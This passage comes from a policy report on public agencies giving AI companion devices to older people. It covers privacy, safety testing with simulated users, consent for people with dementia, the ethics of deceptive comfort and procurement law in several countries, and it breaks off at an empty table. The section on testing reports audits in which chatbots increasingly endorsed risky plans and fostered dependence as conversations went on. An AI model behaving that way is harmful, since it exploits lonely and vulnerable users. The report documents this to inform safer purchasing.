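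The adults in that archive have no such exemption, and recipients of a public companion would be adults. Their records could be more revealing than Character.AI's, since they might cover sleep, pills and who visits. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* includes New York, Florida, Michigan and Washington State among the objectors, and all four provide ElliQ to residents. Those states now have a good reason to ask what would happen to their residents' conversations if a supplier failed.

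Character.AI's service is due to continue, but a failed supplier might also switch off its servers. The recipient would lose her companion without warning, at about the same time as her privacy. An agency can simulate this by having the supplier disconnect a test device for a day. The device might explain the fault, fall back on simpler functions or stop answering.

Similar questions about the data arise when the owner dies. *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI* (Sweatman, 2026) quotes Clara Xie, a doctoral student who is working with older people to study what should happen to a companion robot and its owner's secrets after the owner's death. "We don't know the answers," she says. Until they are known, the agency could ask each recipient at the start what, if anything, relatives may see, and delete the rest. It should test deletion on a dummy account before signing a contract. The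 test must include any company that supplies the LLM, because erasing the doll's memory does not erase copies held elsewhere.

### Why "no harm reported" is weak evidence

Satake and colleagues found no study in which loneliness got worse on average, but an average can hide serious harm to a few people. If 16 people in a group of 18 improve by 2 points and the other two get worse by 8, the group's average still improves by 0.9 points.

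Researchers have often not looked for harm. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reports no serious adverse events attributable to chatbots, but many of the studies it covers did not report on adverse events at all. Only two of the generative AI studies covered by *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* had a formal process for monitoring adverse events, and none defined what would count as one. *Behaviour change techniques in eHealth interventions for older, frail, or sarcopenic adults* found the same weakness in research on older people. Trials recorded adverse events inconsistently, and none described safety monitoring beyond oversight by the researchers.

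The people most at risk are also often missing from studies. The studies reviewed by Satake and colleagues included nobody with cognitive impairment, so they could not have recorded a case like Wongbandue's.

Even perfect records from a small group leave room for a lot of harm. If a harm affects a proportion *p* of users, the chance that none of *n* users suffers it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that is still compatible with seeing no cases, at the usual 95% level, makes that chance 5%:

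(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

If none of 300 users suffers a given harm, the true rate may still be as high as 1 in 100, by what statisticians call the rule of three. At that rate, about eight of New York's 834 planned recipients would be harmed. To lower the limit to 1 in 1,000, an agency would need 3,000 users without a case. For a study of 18 people with no cases, the median size in the review by Satake and colleagues, the exact formula puts the limit at about 15%.

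The rule assumes that researchers would have noticed every case. If they notice only half, the limit for 300 users doubles to 2%. The limit also applies only to people like those studied. If 30 of the 300 had memory problems, the limit for that group is about 10%.

### Testing conversations before anyone receives a device

Simulated users let testers run more conversations and try situations that would be unethical to create with real people. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had one LLM play 30 users. Each had a vulnerability, such as depression or psychosis, and an aim, such as getting approval for a risky plan. Each simulated user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for up to ten turns, making 810 conversations. Another LLM scored the replies, and 27 clinicians rated a sample.

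Concerning behaviour was widespread, though newer models generally did better. It increased as conversations went on, and did so earlier and faster when the simulated user sought dependence on the chatbot, which is close to what some lonely people may want from a companion. Clinicians judged only 1% of the exchanges to be clearly artificial. Their ratings of the same reply correlated at only 0.41, so an agency should have several experts rate each conversation.

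Repeating test questions matters because an LLM can answer the same question differently each time, and a recipient gets only one of those answers when she needs advice. When Xiao and colleagues asked 30 of their questions again, the advice changed in a clinically important way in 10% of cases for ChatGPT, 17% for Gemini and 27% for Doubao.

Test scripts also have to include the crises a chatbot's safety procedures are meant to handle. In *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, experts gave 44 of 48 simulated sessions the highest safety rating. But no simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, so the chatbot's crisis procedure never ran and the ratings provide no evidence about it.

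None of these tests quite meets an agency's needs. GrandGuard and the depression study used older personas but mostly single questions. Weilnhammer and colleagues simulated longer conversations but did not include cognitive impairment among the vulnerabilities. Simulated patients usually think and remember consistently, but *DemMA* (2026) describes a program that imitates dementia, including repetition, contradictory memories and confusion about time. A tester could use something similar to simulate the user.

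An agency could commission 20 personas covering the harms above, such as a man with chest pain who keeps changing the subject and a woman with dementia who asks the device to take her home. Running each 300 times would give 6,000 conversations. If a persona produces no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate for that situation, though real people will say things the script did not include. Some runs should begin with weeks of stored conversation, and some should play recordings of older voices into the microphone.

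Clinicians could not reasonably score all 6,000 conversations, which would take 500 hours at five minutes each. An LLM could score them all, and clinicians could read every conversation it flags and 600 chosen at random from the rest. This would take about 50 hours, plus the time to read the flagged conversations. The random sample is essential because automated scorers make mistakes. The one that Moore and colleagues used agreed with human judgements 78% of the time.

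The failure rate an agency should accept depends on how serious the harm is. Suppose 40 of New York's 834 recipients each tell the robot once a year that they want to die. A companion that mishandles half of those conversations would fail 20 people a year, while one that mishandles 1 in 100 would fail one person about every two and a half years. An agency might accept a failure rate of 1 in 20 for a less serious harm, such as a clumsy reply about a late husband. It should set these limits before testing, retest whenever the supplier changes the model, and monitor recipients after launch.

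## Who can agree to an AI companion when memory or judgement is failing?

An AI companion listens and talks in someone's home, so that person has to agree to it, however well it performs in safety tests. Most older people can weigh this up as they would any other offer, but people with dementia or milder memory problems may not understand what they are accepting, or may forget that they accepted it.

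### What mental capacity means

Mental capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at the time it has to be made. A woman may be unable to manage her savings but able to decide whether she wants an AI companion. She may also decide better in the morning than in the evening.

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, turns this idea into a test. People lack capacity for a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to do any one of four things:

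- understand the relevant information
- retain it
- use or weigh it in reaching a decision
- communicate the decision, by speech or any other means

A person is assumed to have capacity, and anyone who doubts it must show that incapacity is more likely than not. They must first take all practicable steps to help the person decide, such as using plain words or pictures. Neither age nor an unwise choice proves incapacity. Someone who can remember the information only briefly may still have capacity.

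New York's screening for ElliQ excludes anyone with dementia, which may be a sensible precaution while nobody knows how safe the device is for them. But a diagnosis does not determine whether someone can consent. *A Dashboard for Managing an Ecosystem and People With Dementia*, the protocol for a technology pilot in Italy, the Netherlands and Taiwan, notes that people in the early stages may still understand simplified consent forms and express preferences that match their values.

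The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 1* (2014), which interprets the UN disability convention's Article 12 on equality before the law, rejects the English kind of test. The committee separates mental capacity, a person's decision-making skills, from legal capacity, the right to make decisions that the law recognises. In its view, poor decision-making skills never justify removing that right. It objects that officials apply capacity tests in a discriminatory way and presume they can accurately assess the inner workings of another person's mind. It says states should instead provide support, such as a trusted person who helps with the decision. If nobody can establish what the person wants after significant efforts, the committee says others should act on the best interpretation of the person's "will and preferences" rather than their supposed best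 interests.

A man with dementia may wave an AI companion away even though his care home's manager thinks it would calm him. Under the English Act, the manager must consider his wishes but may decide that other factors outweigh them. In the committee's view, his refusal settles the matter. The committee's approach gives less guidance when his past and present preferences conflict. If he hated gadgets for 60 years but now enjoys a talking doll, someone still has to decide which preference to follow. His present pleasure should probably count for more when the device records nothing and staff can easily take it away.

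### What a person has to grasp about a companion

An English judge faced a similar question about the internet. According to *Re A* (2019), a case summary by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, Mr Justice Cobb had to decide what people must understand before they can choose for themselves whether to use the internet and social media. He included only salient facts, for instance that people online may lie about who they are. He left out the risk of addiction because many users with full capacity never think about it or don't care. The test should not demand more of people with impairments than other people manage.

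A list for AI companions could follow the same approach.

| What the person has to grasp | A question that checks it |
|---|---|
| It is a machine, and no person is speaking | "Who is talking when it talks to you?" |
| It hears, and may see, what happens in the room and keeps some of it | "What happens to the things you tell it?" |
| Other people, such as a case manager or a daughter, may learn some of this | "Who could find out what you said to it?" |
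| It may break or go away, and she can return it without losing other help | "What would you do if you no longer wanted it?" |

Nobody needs to understand how an LLM works to have capacity to agree to an AI companion. On Cobb's reasoning, they probably wouldn't need to understand the risk of becoming too attached either. The agency should still tell everyone about that risk, because it must explain more than a person must understand to have capacity.

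Accepting the device and sharing its recordings are separate decisions. If a woman knows that ElliQ is a machine but cannot understand that her case manager receives reports from it, she can decide whether to have the robot but not whether to share the reports. The simplest solution is to give her a robot with reporting switched off. Dividing decisions this finely can produce odd results. In a linked case, Cobb had to treat a woman as able to decide where to live but unable to decide about her care, and he remarked that this was artificial.

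### Three people offered the same device

A lonely man with full capacity may answer all four questions easily, then talk to the companion for five hours a day. His daughter may find this sad, but the decision is still his. The agency owes him accurate information and a real chance to refuse, which means telling him that his home-care hours do not depend on his answer.

He could also write down what he would want if he later forgot that the companion was a machine. The UN committee regards such advance planning as an important form of support, and the English Act requires anyone deciding for him later to consider his written statements. But these statements may go out of date. *Non-death loss and GenAI*, an ethics paper on digital imitations of people with dementia, questions whether earlier consent remains valid once the technology does things nobody could have foreseen. For example, if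 he agreed to scripted reminders, he has not necessarily agreed to an LLM that replaces them after an update.

A woman with mild impairment might understand everything at each setup visit and forget it by evening. Something similar happened in a Norwegian study of Komp, a simple screen that connects older people with their relatives. According to *Domestication as Stabilisation*, four participants had dementia. The health professionals who recruited them considered all four able to consent, and each signed the form. When the researcher returned for the interviews, some of the four mistook the researcher for a technician or the inventor of Komp. The research team then invited close relatives to sit in and worked out the questions together with the participants.

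Under the English test, she had capacity that morning even though she later forgot. But the microphone stays on after she has forgotten about it, so she needs reminders in the room, such as a card beside the device that reads "This is a machine. It can hear you. Press the red button to turn it off."

A person's answers over several visits are better evidence than any one signature. If she answered at random, she would say yes on four visits in a row only one time in 16. But a polite person may say yes to everything, so on some visits the worker should ask whether to take the device away, so that she has to say no to keep it. A different person should ask that question, with the device switched off, because a companion that says it loves her could influence her answer.

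**A care home resident with advanced dementia** believes the device is her daughter. She cannot answer the first question, however simply staff explain it, so she lacks capacity to make this decision. She enjoys the conversations, but because she mistakes the device for her daughter, she may tell it things she would tell only her daughter, wait at the door for a visit it seemed to promise, or treat her real daughter as a stranger.

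Before introducing a companion, the home should try things that might comfort her without this confusion, such as calls from her daughter or a soft toy. The Act also requires a decision-maker to consider whether a less restrictive option would work as well. If she already has the device and it calms her, removing it suddenly could cause grief. Staff could instead change its name and voice, turn off recording, limit it to short sessions with someone nearby, and withdraw it gradually if she becomes distressed.

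Some products make this confusion more likely. Omidi and colleagues describe MemoryCompanion, an LLM system that uses personalised avatars and voices to seem familiar to people with dementia. An agency should not allow a companion to imitate a relative's voice for someone who cannot tell it from the real one.

### What can stand in for a signature

When someone in England cannot consent to an AI companion, an attorney they appointed earlier or a deputy appointed by a court may have the authority to decide for them. Otherwise the person providing the care decides, based on a reasonable belief about the recipient's best interests. Whoever decides must consider the recipient's past and present wishes, encourage them to take part in the decision, and consult family and carers where practicable. A relative without formal authority can give a view but cannot veto the decision. Relatives may want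 the companion for their own peace of mind, so the agency should ask them what the recipient would have chosen rather than whether they approve.

A proxy decision only permits the agency to offer the device. The person should still give assent, an expressed willingness to take part, each time it is offered. In the Australian trial of PARO, a robotic seal, Moyle and colleagues obtained written consent from residents who could give it and from next of kin for the others. A research assistant then asked for the resident's spoken assent at every session, up to 30 times in ten weeks.

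Consent did not guarantee participation. In the homes that received the robot or the toy, 313 residents had consented, themselves or through next of kin, but 27 refused or were unavailable before the sessions began. Residents in the robot group then had an average of 25.8 of their 30 sessions. Some of the missed sessions may have been refusals, and others were probably due to illness or appointments.

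The procedure suited PARO because an assistant brought the robot for 15 minutes and then took it away. Nobody can ask permission each time a companion speaks in a private flat. The procedure also relied on speech, which some people with advanced dementia have lost. For them, staff would have to look for other signs of agreement, such as the person reaching for the device or turning towards it.

In June 2026, the UK Supreme Court held in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* that people who lack capacity to decide where they live may still give or withhold valid consent to confinement in care through their wishes and feelings. They need enough awareness of their situation to know, and to communicate, whether they are happy with it. Where there is serious doubt, nobody should infer consent. The ruling does not cover AI companions, but an agency could apply the same threshold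 to them, and a resident who sits silently beside a talking doll would not meet it.

Dissent should carry more weight than assent. If a resident objects to a companion, staff should take it away, because hardly anyone needs one urgently enough to justify overriding her. If she smiles at it, that does not justify keeping a device that is bad for her in other ways. She may object by covering it with a towel, turning it to the wall or leaving the room. Staff should note what happened just before, since anger can have several causes, as it did in the PARO trial.

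For a device that stays in the home, the best substitute for a single signature is process consent, which means checking repeatedly whether the person still wants it. *Development and pilot validation of a European ethical framework for decision-making*, on dementia care, also describes consent as a process and competence as varying between tasks and over time. A worker could learn from the family how the person usually shows yes and no, then visit weekly for a month and monthly after that. That makes about 15 conversations in the first year, or two and a half hours at ten minutes each. An agency that cannot spare that time should not give companions to people who forget they have one.

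### Consent to research and consent to a service

An agency that runs a trial is asking a person both to accept a robot and to join a study. She may want the robot but not the questionnaires. If she can get the robot only by joining the study, the agency should state this plainly on the consent form.

English law also gives people without capacity different protections in research than in everyday care. The table combines the care rules with the research sections of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* as Parliament passed it.

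| | Research | Care service |
|---|---|---|
| Outside approval | An appointed body must approve the project | The Act requires none for an ordinary care decision |
| Who is consulted | An unpaid carer or someone interested in the person's welfare, or failing that someone unconnected with the project | Family, carers and any attorney, where practicable |
| What justifies it | Possible benefit to the person without a disproportionate burden, or useful knowledge at negligible risk | The person's best interests |
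| If the person objects | It stops, unless it protects them from harm, pain or discomfort | The decision-maker weighs the objection |

Someone in a ten-week trial therefore has stronger protection than someone who receives the same device as a service for three years. An agency can close much of this gap by applying the research rule on objections to its service.

In the Australian trial, next of kin gave consent. In England, the person consulted about research advises on what the participant would have wanted, and researchers must leave the participant out if that person thinks they would have declined. Researchers usually judge capacity themselves, according to the Health Research Authority's *Mental Capacity Act* guidance, even though they need participants. Consulting a care professional with no stake in recruitment would help. *Project DECIDE II*, a German trial of care planning, allows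 proxy consent where capacity is in doubt but still requires the participant's assent.

Two of the English conditions matter particularly for companions. The research must concern the impairing condition, its treatment or the care of people who have it, so a general loneliness trial probably could not include a few people who lack capacity. It would have to study companionship for people with dementia specifically. If the research is justified only by the knowledge it would produce, it must not interfere significantly with privacy. That would be hard to argue if the companion's microphone is always on, so researchers would have to show that participants might benefit from the device itself.

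### Is the comfort a deception?

Even a careful best-interests decision faces the objection that Robert and Linda Sparrow raised against care robots, that their comfort rests on deception. For AI companions, the argument has five steps:

1. The companion behaves as if it cares about the person.
2. It does not care.
3. The comfort it gives depends on the person believing that it does.
4. Comfort that depends on such a false belief is not a real benefit.
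5. Nobody should deliberately create such a belief in a person who has not agreed to it.

If all five steps hold, agencies should not supply companions. Most defenders accept that current devices don't care about anyone, and different design can make the first step less true. ElliQ's claims of affection are already weaker than Hyodol's.

The third step is the weakest. Some CareCall users enjoyed talking to what they knew was a machine, much as readers cry over characters they know are invented. But people may know they are talking to a machine and still half-believe that someone cares. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning some users to hear regular reminders that the companion is a machine. If those users benefited as much as the others, the comfort would not depend on the illusion.

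The argument is much stronger for the resident who thinks she is talking to her daughter. Philosophers disagree about its fourth step in her case. Some hold that an hour of calm is good for her whatever caused it, while others hold that a good life includes people who really care. What she would have thought of this before her illness should count for a lot, and her relatives may know.

Defenders reply to the fifth step that carers already deceive people with dementia out of kindness. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (2025) explains that carers often have to choose between correcting a mistaken belief, lying and distracting the person. For example, a nurse might tell a distressed widower that his wife is "at the shops". Many people call this a therapeutic fib, and it may be the kindest answer available.

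The comparison supports companions only up to a point. The nurse responds to a belief the widower already holds, watches his face and can adjust. A doll programmed to call its owner "Grandma" introduces a false relationship and repeats it every day, whether or not it helps. Its maker also profits from the attachment. PARO is a milder case. A resident may think the seal is alive, but it makes no false statements. An agency worried about deception could start with a plush toy like the one in the Australian trial.

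The same review notes that other people usually decide whether to deceive someone with dementia, without discussing it with that person. An agency can do better by asking soon after diagnosis, while most people can still answer: "If one day you thought a robot was a real cat, would you mind us leaving it with you?"

### What older people want

A study from Singapore gives some support to honest design. Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don’t Pretend To Be Human* (2026) reports that 140 people aged 60 to 89 tried Ami Chat, an LLM voice chatbot that appears as a cartoon Singaporean woman. People were more inclined to use it if they found it authentic and felt the conversation went both ways, and less inclined if they saw it as more human-like.

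*Older Adults' Attitude Towards and Intent to Use of AI-Powered Conversational Agents* (Sou, Lau and colleagues, 2025), a pilot with 32 people, does not establish whether making a chatbot more human-like changes people's intention to use it. Everyone used the same chatbot, so the study did not compare a human-like version with one that was plainly a machine. People who already disliked the idea of using a chatbot may also have been more struck by how human it seemed. The pilot measured intentions after about 20 minutes of use, and these may differ from what people do after a month.

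Another study, *Why should I use social chatbots?*, found no correlation between a social chatbot's human-likeness and the intention to use it among potential users in general. Together, the two results suggest that an agency would lose few users by requiring companions to present themselves as machines.

Less is known about what people with dementia want, partly because others often speak for them. In *Cultural Feasibility of Conversational Robots for Dementia Care in India*, a carer said that the man they looked after "would feel like somebody is talking to him". This is the carer's view of his loneliness, though it may be right. Another participant hoped a robot would help with connecting to grandchildren. Dementia professionals in the study thought robots would suit people with early to moderate dementia who can still hold a conversation. The MindTalker users, who had early dementia,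 spoke for themselves and stressed that it could not replace people.

### The cost of leaving people out

Researchers often exclude people who lack capacity from trials because consent takes longer, questionnaires work badly and the risks seem higher. These reasons are understandable, and exclusion protects people with dementia from the risks of a trial, but agencies and care homes then give them devices that nobody has tested on people like them. Hyodol dolls are already in South Korean nursing homes, where many residents are likely to have dementia.

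Screening at enrolment is not enough, because some people's memories will fail later. If one in 20 of New York's 834 planned recipients developed dementia each year, about 80 would have it after two years. They would already have a robot and perhaps be attached to it, and the state would have no evidence on whether they should keep it.

An agency also cannot assume that results from people with good memories apply to people with dementia. PARO did more for residents with milder impairment, and speech recognition makes many more errors with speakers who have dementia. A talking companion's effect might shrink as dementia advances, or grow if the person enjoys hearing the same story every morning. Omidi and colleagues write that scholars are only beginning to study informed consent and emotional dependency among people with dementia who use LLM companions.

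Researchers are sometimes right to exclude people from a trial, because nobody should have to sit with something that frightens them. *Social robots in advanced dementia*, the Spanish trial of PARO and the humanoid robot NAO, left out anyone who was afraid of the robots or of the dog also used in the trial. But the results of such a trial cover only people who are not afraid, so researchers should report how many people they excluded, and an agency should check for fear before it leaves a device with anyone.

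The PARO trial included residents at every stage of dementia, and the Helsinki trial of nature groups also included people with dementia. Neither trial involved a machine that talks and records, so a first trial of companions for people who lack capacity should be more cautious. It could start with short supervised sessions and no stored audio, and leave devices in the room only if participants continue to welcome the companion.

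## What do existing rules already require of a public buyer?

Mental capacity law governs who can accept an AI companion. Other rules cover what the supplier must disclose, what the agency must check, and sometimes what evidence the agency should see before buying. Lawmakers wrote most of these other rules with hospital software or chatbot apps in mind.

Suppose an agency wants to buy 500 tabletop companions for people over 75 who live alone. The device uses an LLM, remembers earlier conversations, asks about the user's mood without prompting, and sends a case manager a weekly summary of sleep and mood. The supplier advertises it for "companionship and wellbeing". The checks the agency would have to make depend heavily on where it is.

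### England's evidence standards

In England, the agency could use the *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018, last updated in August 2022) from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on what works. The framework covers digital products that health and social care bodies buy, including wellness products. It sorts products into three tiers by purpose, and its 21 standards vary by tier.

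| Tier | Typical product | Evidence of effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| A | Software that saves staff time, with no measurable effect on an individual's health | A successful pilot |
| B | Messaging with carers, symptom diaries, general health advice | A successful pilot |
| C, informs care | Personalised health guidance, or data sent to care staff for later review | A pilot, plus evidence for the claimed benefits, such as a real-world evaluation |
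| C, drives care | Software that predicts risk or decides who needs help first | A pilot, plus at least one high-quality study showing better outcomes |
| C, diagnoses | Software that detects a disease | A pilot, plus at least one high-quality study, such as a test of accuracy |
| C, treats | Therapy for a condition | A pilot, plus at least one high-quality experimental or quasi-experimental study, preferably randomised |

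The imaginary device belongs in tier C because it sends information about sleep and mood to a case manager, so the supplier would have to show that it works. But for products that only inform care, a real-world evaluation can be enough, and the framework recommends a comparison group but does not require one. A supplier could submit a survey like the one behind New York's 95% figure, and a lenient evaluator might accept it.

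If the supplier removed the weekly summary and any personalised health tips, the device would probably drop to tier B or fit no tier well. The supplier would then need only a pilot, which a statement from the pilot site can document. Yet the conversation, which is meant to relieve loneliness, would be the same.

Some of the other standards would help this agency. The supplier must state whether the product would replace a step in current care, complement it or add to it, and must compare its expected costs and benefits with those of current care. Products for vulnerable people need safeguarding measures. Studies should test the product itself, so a supplier that cited PARO trials in support of a talking robot would have to justify relying on them.

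The framework is weaker on updates. The supplier and the evaluator agree on how to report changes in performance, but a new evaluation is due only if the product's purpose changes. ElliQ's purpose stayed the same when Intuition Robotics added generative AI, so that update would not have required a new evaluation.

The framework is voluntary, and meeting its standards does not mean that NICE has assessed or endorsed a product. NHS buyers may also ask for the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, which cover areas such as clinical safety and data security. A shorter version of the criteria's form replaced the old one on 6 April 2026, according to HTN's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria refreshed to create “simpler, more trusted pathway”* (2026). But local councils arrange most publicly funded social care in England, so the buyer of a companion might not be part of the NHS.

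An agency can use a reduced set of 16 standards for products in evidence-generation programmes. This set omits the requirement to show effectiveness in advance but still requires a plan for collecting data. A trial of AI companions would fit this route well.

### Federal rules in the United States

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) known as M-25-21, sets rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. It does not bind New York's Office for the Aging, which is a state agency. Federal grants to a state programme probably don't change this, since the state would still be the user. A federal body, such as the Department of Veterans Affairs, would have to comply if it gave companions to older people.

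The main duties apply only to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect matters such as privacy, health or safety. OMB presumes that patient risk assessment in healthcare is high-impact. The weekly mood summaries probably qualify if a nurse uses them to decide whom to visit. The companion's conversations may not qualify, because no official bases a decision on them, although bad advice about a ceiling light could do more harm than a wrong summary.

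Before using an AI system for a high-impact purpose, the agency must test it, if necessary by asking it questions and observing the answers. The agency must also write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, privacy and costs, and a colleague who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. After launch, the agency must monitor the system, reassess it after significant changes and stop using it if the system cannot meet the requirements.

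The impact assessment must compare the expected benefit with the agency's existing processes. This comes close to requiring the agency to consider whether a companion does more good than a weekly phone call. But the agency may support its comparison with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis", so a collection of positive testimonials might be enough.

Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration, the agency's chief AI officer approves them, and people can opt in and out where possible. The agency must still follow the usual practices where practicable. OMB sets no maximum size, so an agency might call a year-long deployment of 500 robots a pilot. The exemption does not require the agency to measure loneliness.

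Federal agencies must also now decide at the outset whether a purchase involves high-impact AI, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires LLM contracts to include terms on "Unbiased AI Principles", which concern truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A federal agency buying a companion would need a contract term on political bias, but these rules would not require one on loneliness.

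### The EU's AI Act

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or their social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A companion that persuaded a confused widower to hand over his savings would probably break the ban, but it would be much harder to apply to one that kept him up another hour by sighing whenever he said goodnight.

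Suppliers must also design conversational systems so that users know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. This duty has applied since August 2026.

Keeping someone company is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but some features or uses could make a companion high-risk. If it infers mood from a person's voice or face, it is probably an emotion recognition system, which is on the list. Inferring mood from words alone probably doesn't count, because the definition covers only inferences from biometric data. A companion would also be high-risk if the agency used it to assess who qualifies for home care.

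The EU has postponed the duties for these listed uses to December 2027. It has postponed those for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices, to August 2028. Once the duties apply, the supplier of a high-risk companion will need risk management, technical documentation and a way for people to oversee the system. A public body will generally have to assess the companion's effects on fundamental rights before using it. An agency that bought the imaginary device today would need to ask how it detects mood, because that could determine whether these duties eventually apply.

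### New York and California

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines an AI companion as a system that simulates a sustained human-like relationship, which can be platonic, by remembering earlier sessions, asking emotional questions without prompting and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The imaginary device meets all of these conditions, and ElliQ probably does too. A chatbot that only responds to users' requests would fall outside the law, even if a lonely person talked to it every evening.

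The duties fall on "operators", defined as people, firms and other business entities that provide a companion. The definition does not mention public bodies, and AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* classes the law as applying mainly to the private sector. The supplier is therefore probably responsible for compliance, even though the state hands out the device.

New York requires operators of AI companions to tell users at the start of an interaction that they are not communicating with a human. Operators need not repeat this opening notice more than once a day, but they must remind users at least every three hours if the interaction continues. They must also make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal talk and refer the user to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). The attorney general can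 seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day (Mitrani, *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*), roughly what the state pays for nine ElliQs over two years.

A supplier can meet the duty on suicidal talk without responding well to such talk. If a woman tells the device that she wants to die, the supplier can comply by having it tell her to call 988, even if she cannot find her phone. The law does not require anyone to alert her case manager or to measure how often the device misses such remarks.

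California's law, most of which took effect in January 2026, covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, according to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025). Its definition is broader than New York's because it does not require the chatbot to ask unprompted questions. Bass, Berry & Sims, a law firm, says the law also covers anyone who makes such a chatbot available to users, not just its developer. A California agency should ask its lawyers whether giving people companions makes it an operator under the law.

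California operators must have a protocol for suicidal talk too. From July 2027 they must report on it every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. The California Legislature's *Companion Chatbots* also allows people injured by a violation to sue. The reports could eventually give agencies a way to compare suppliers, which they lack now.

California's disclosure rule is weaker than New York's. Under Counsel Stack's *California § 22602* (2025), an operator must give notice only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. Few reasonable people would mistake a device like ElliQ, which looks like a talking lamp, for a person, so its supplier might never have to give notice to an adult. A care home resident who mistakes the device for her daughter needs the notice far more than a reasonable person does. The EU's exception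 for obvious cases has the same weakness. New York requires the notice however machine-like the device seems, although a resident with advanced dementia may not understand it. In July 2026 a bill to amend the California rule was still before a committee, according to LegiScan's *CA SB300*, so a buyer should check the current wording.

### China, South Korea and Japan

China regulates emotional AI services in more detail than any of these places. Its interim measures, which took effect on 15 July 2026, cover services that imitate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction to the public (Chen, 2026, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*). One article encourages using the technology to provide companionship for older people, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

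The supplier of the imaginary device would have to file a safety assessment with the provincial internet regulator before launch. It would have to file another if new technology changed the service significantly, as a switch from scripts to an LLM probably would. It would also need to:

- collect an emergency contact for each user, and alert that person if the user is clearly at risk of suicide or serious financial loss
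- remind users that they are talking to AI if they seem overly dependent, and draw attention to the time after every two hours of continuous use
- display safety warnings prominently for older users and respond promptly to their requests for help
- let users copy and delete their conversations, and share them with others only with explicit consent or where the law allows it
- give notice before shutting the service down, where possible

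The consent rule would affect the weekly summary because the case manager is a third party. Notice of a shutdown addresses a harm that American laws on AI companions do not cover, though notice alone would not keep the device working.

The measures also forbid suppliers from encouraging emotional dependence in ways that damage users' real relationships, or from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact. An earlier draft would also have banned services that simulate family relationships for older users, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. The final version bans virtual relatives only for minors, so suppliers can still offer older people a doll that plays a grandchild.

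In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the Chinese legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the measures for identifying vulnerable groups by a single criterion and propose adding mental condition. Their criticism is reasonable because a 55-year-old with early dementia may need more protection than a healthy 80-year-old but would not qualify for the special provisions on older users.

The fines under China's measures are small. The maximum, for violations that harm someone's life or health, is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). New York pays about that much for 18 ElliQs over two years. The power to shut down a service is probably a stronger deterrent. The firm also thinks the measures are unlikely to reach suppliers based outside China.

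South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI. This would apply to a doll like Hyodol, which uses ChatGPT. Japanese prefectures have subsidised care robots, but neither Japan nor South Korea appears to have a national rule requiring local governments to see evidence that a companion reduces loneliness before paying for it, although individual tenders may require it.

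### Wellness products and medical devices

Whether a product is a medical device depends largely on what its maker claims it is for. In the United States, medical devices are products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration generally leaves low-risk products alone if their makers claim only to support general wellness. Loneliness is not a disease, so a maker can usually promise company without making a medical claim, but a promise to treat depression is a medical claim.

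In Britain, a digital therapy seeking a NICE recommendation must be registered as a medical device and have documented clinical and economic evidence, according to Maudsley BRC, a mental health research centre in London. Under NICE's evidence framework, it would count as treating a condition, so its supplier would need at least one high-quality study, preferably a randomised trial.

Suppose a health department buys the 500 companions, gives them to people with high scores on a depression questionnaire, and counts lower scores as success. The department is using the device to treat depression, but the supplier never claimed that it treats depression. Nobody has to produce the evidence that a treatment would need. That evidence may not exist, since the pooled trials described earlier found no clear effect of companionship devices on depression.

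In England an evaluator could close part of this gap. NICE defines a product's intended purpose by the manufacturer's intent but also considers how people are likely to use it. The evaluator could therefore classify the companion as a treatment and ask for a trial, however the manufacturer advertises it. China's measures require services that involve healthcare to also meet the health authorities' rules.

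An agency can ask for evidence that matches its own reason for buying. Regulating every companion as a medical device would not guarantee that evidence, because a supplier might win approval on depression scores alone and the agency would still not know whether users were less lonely. Such regulation would also be excessive for a device that only chats and plays music to people who enjoy it.

### What the agency would have checked

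The table follows the imaginary purchase through the main sets of rules.

| Where | What someone would have to check | Evidence on loneliness |
|---|---|---|
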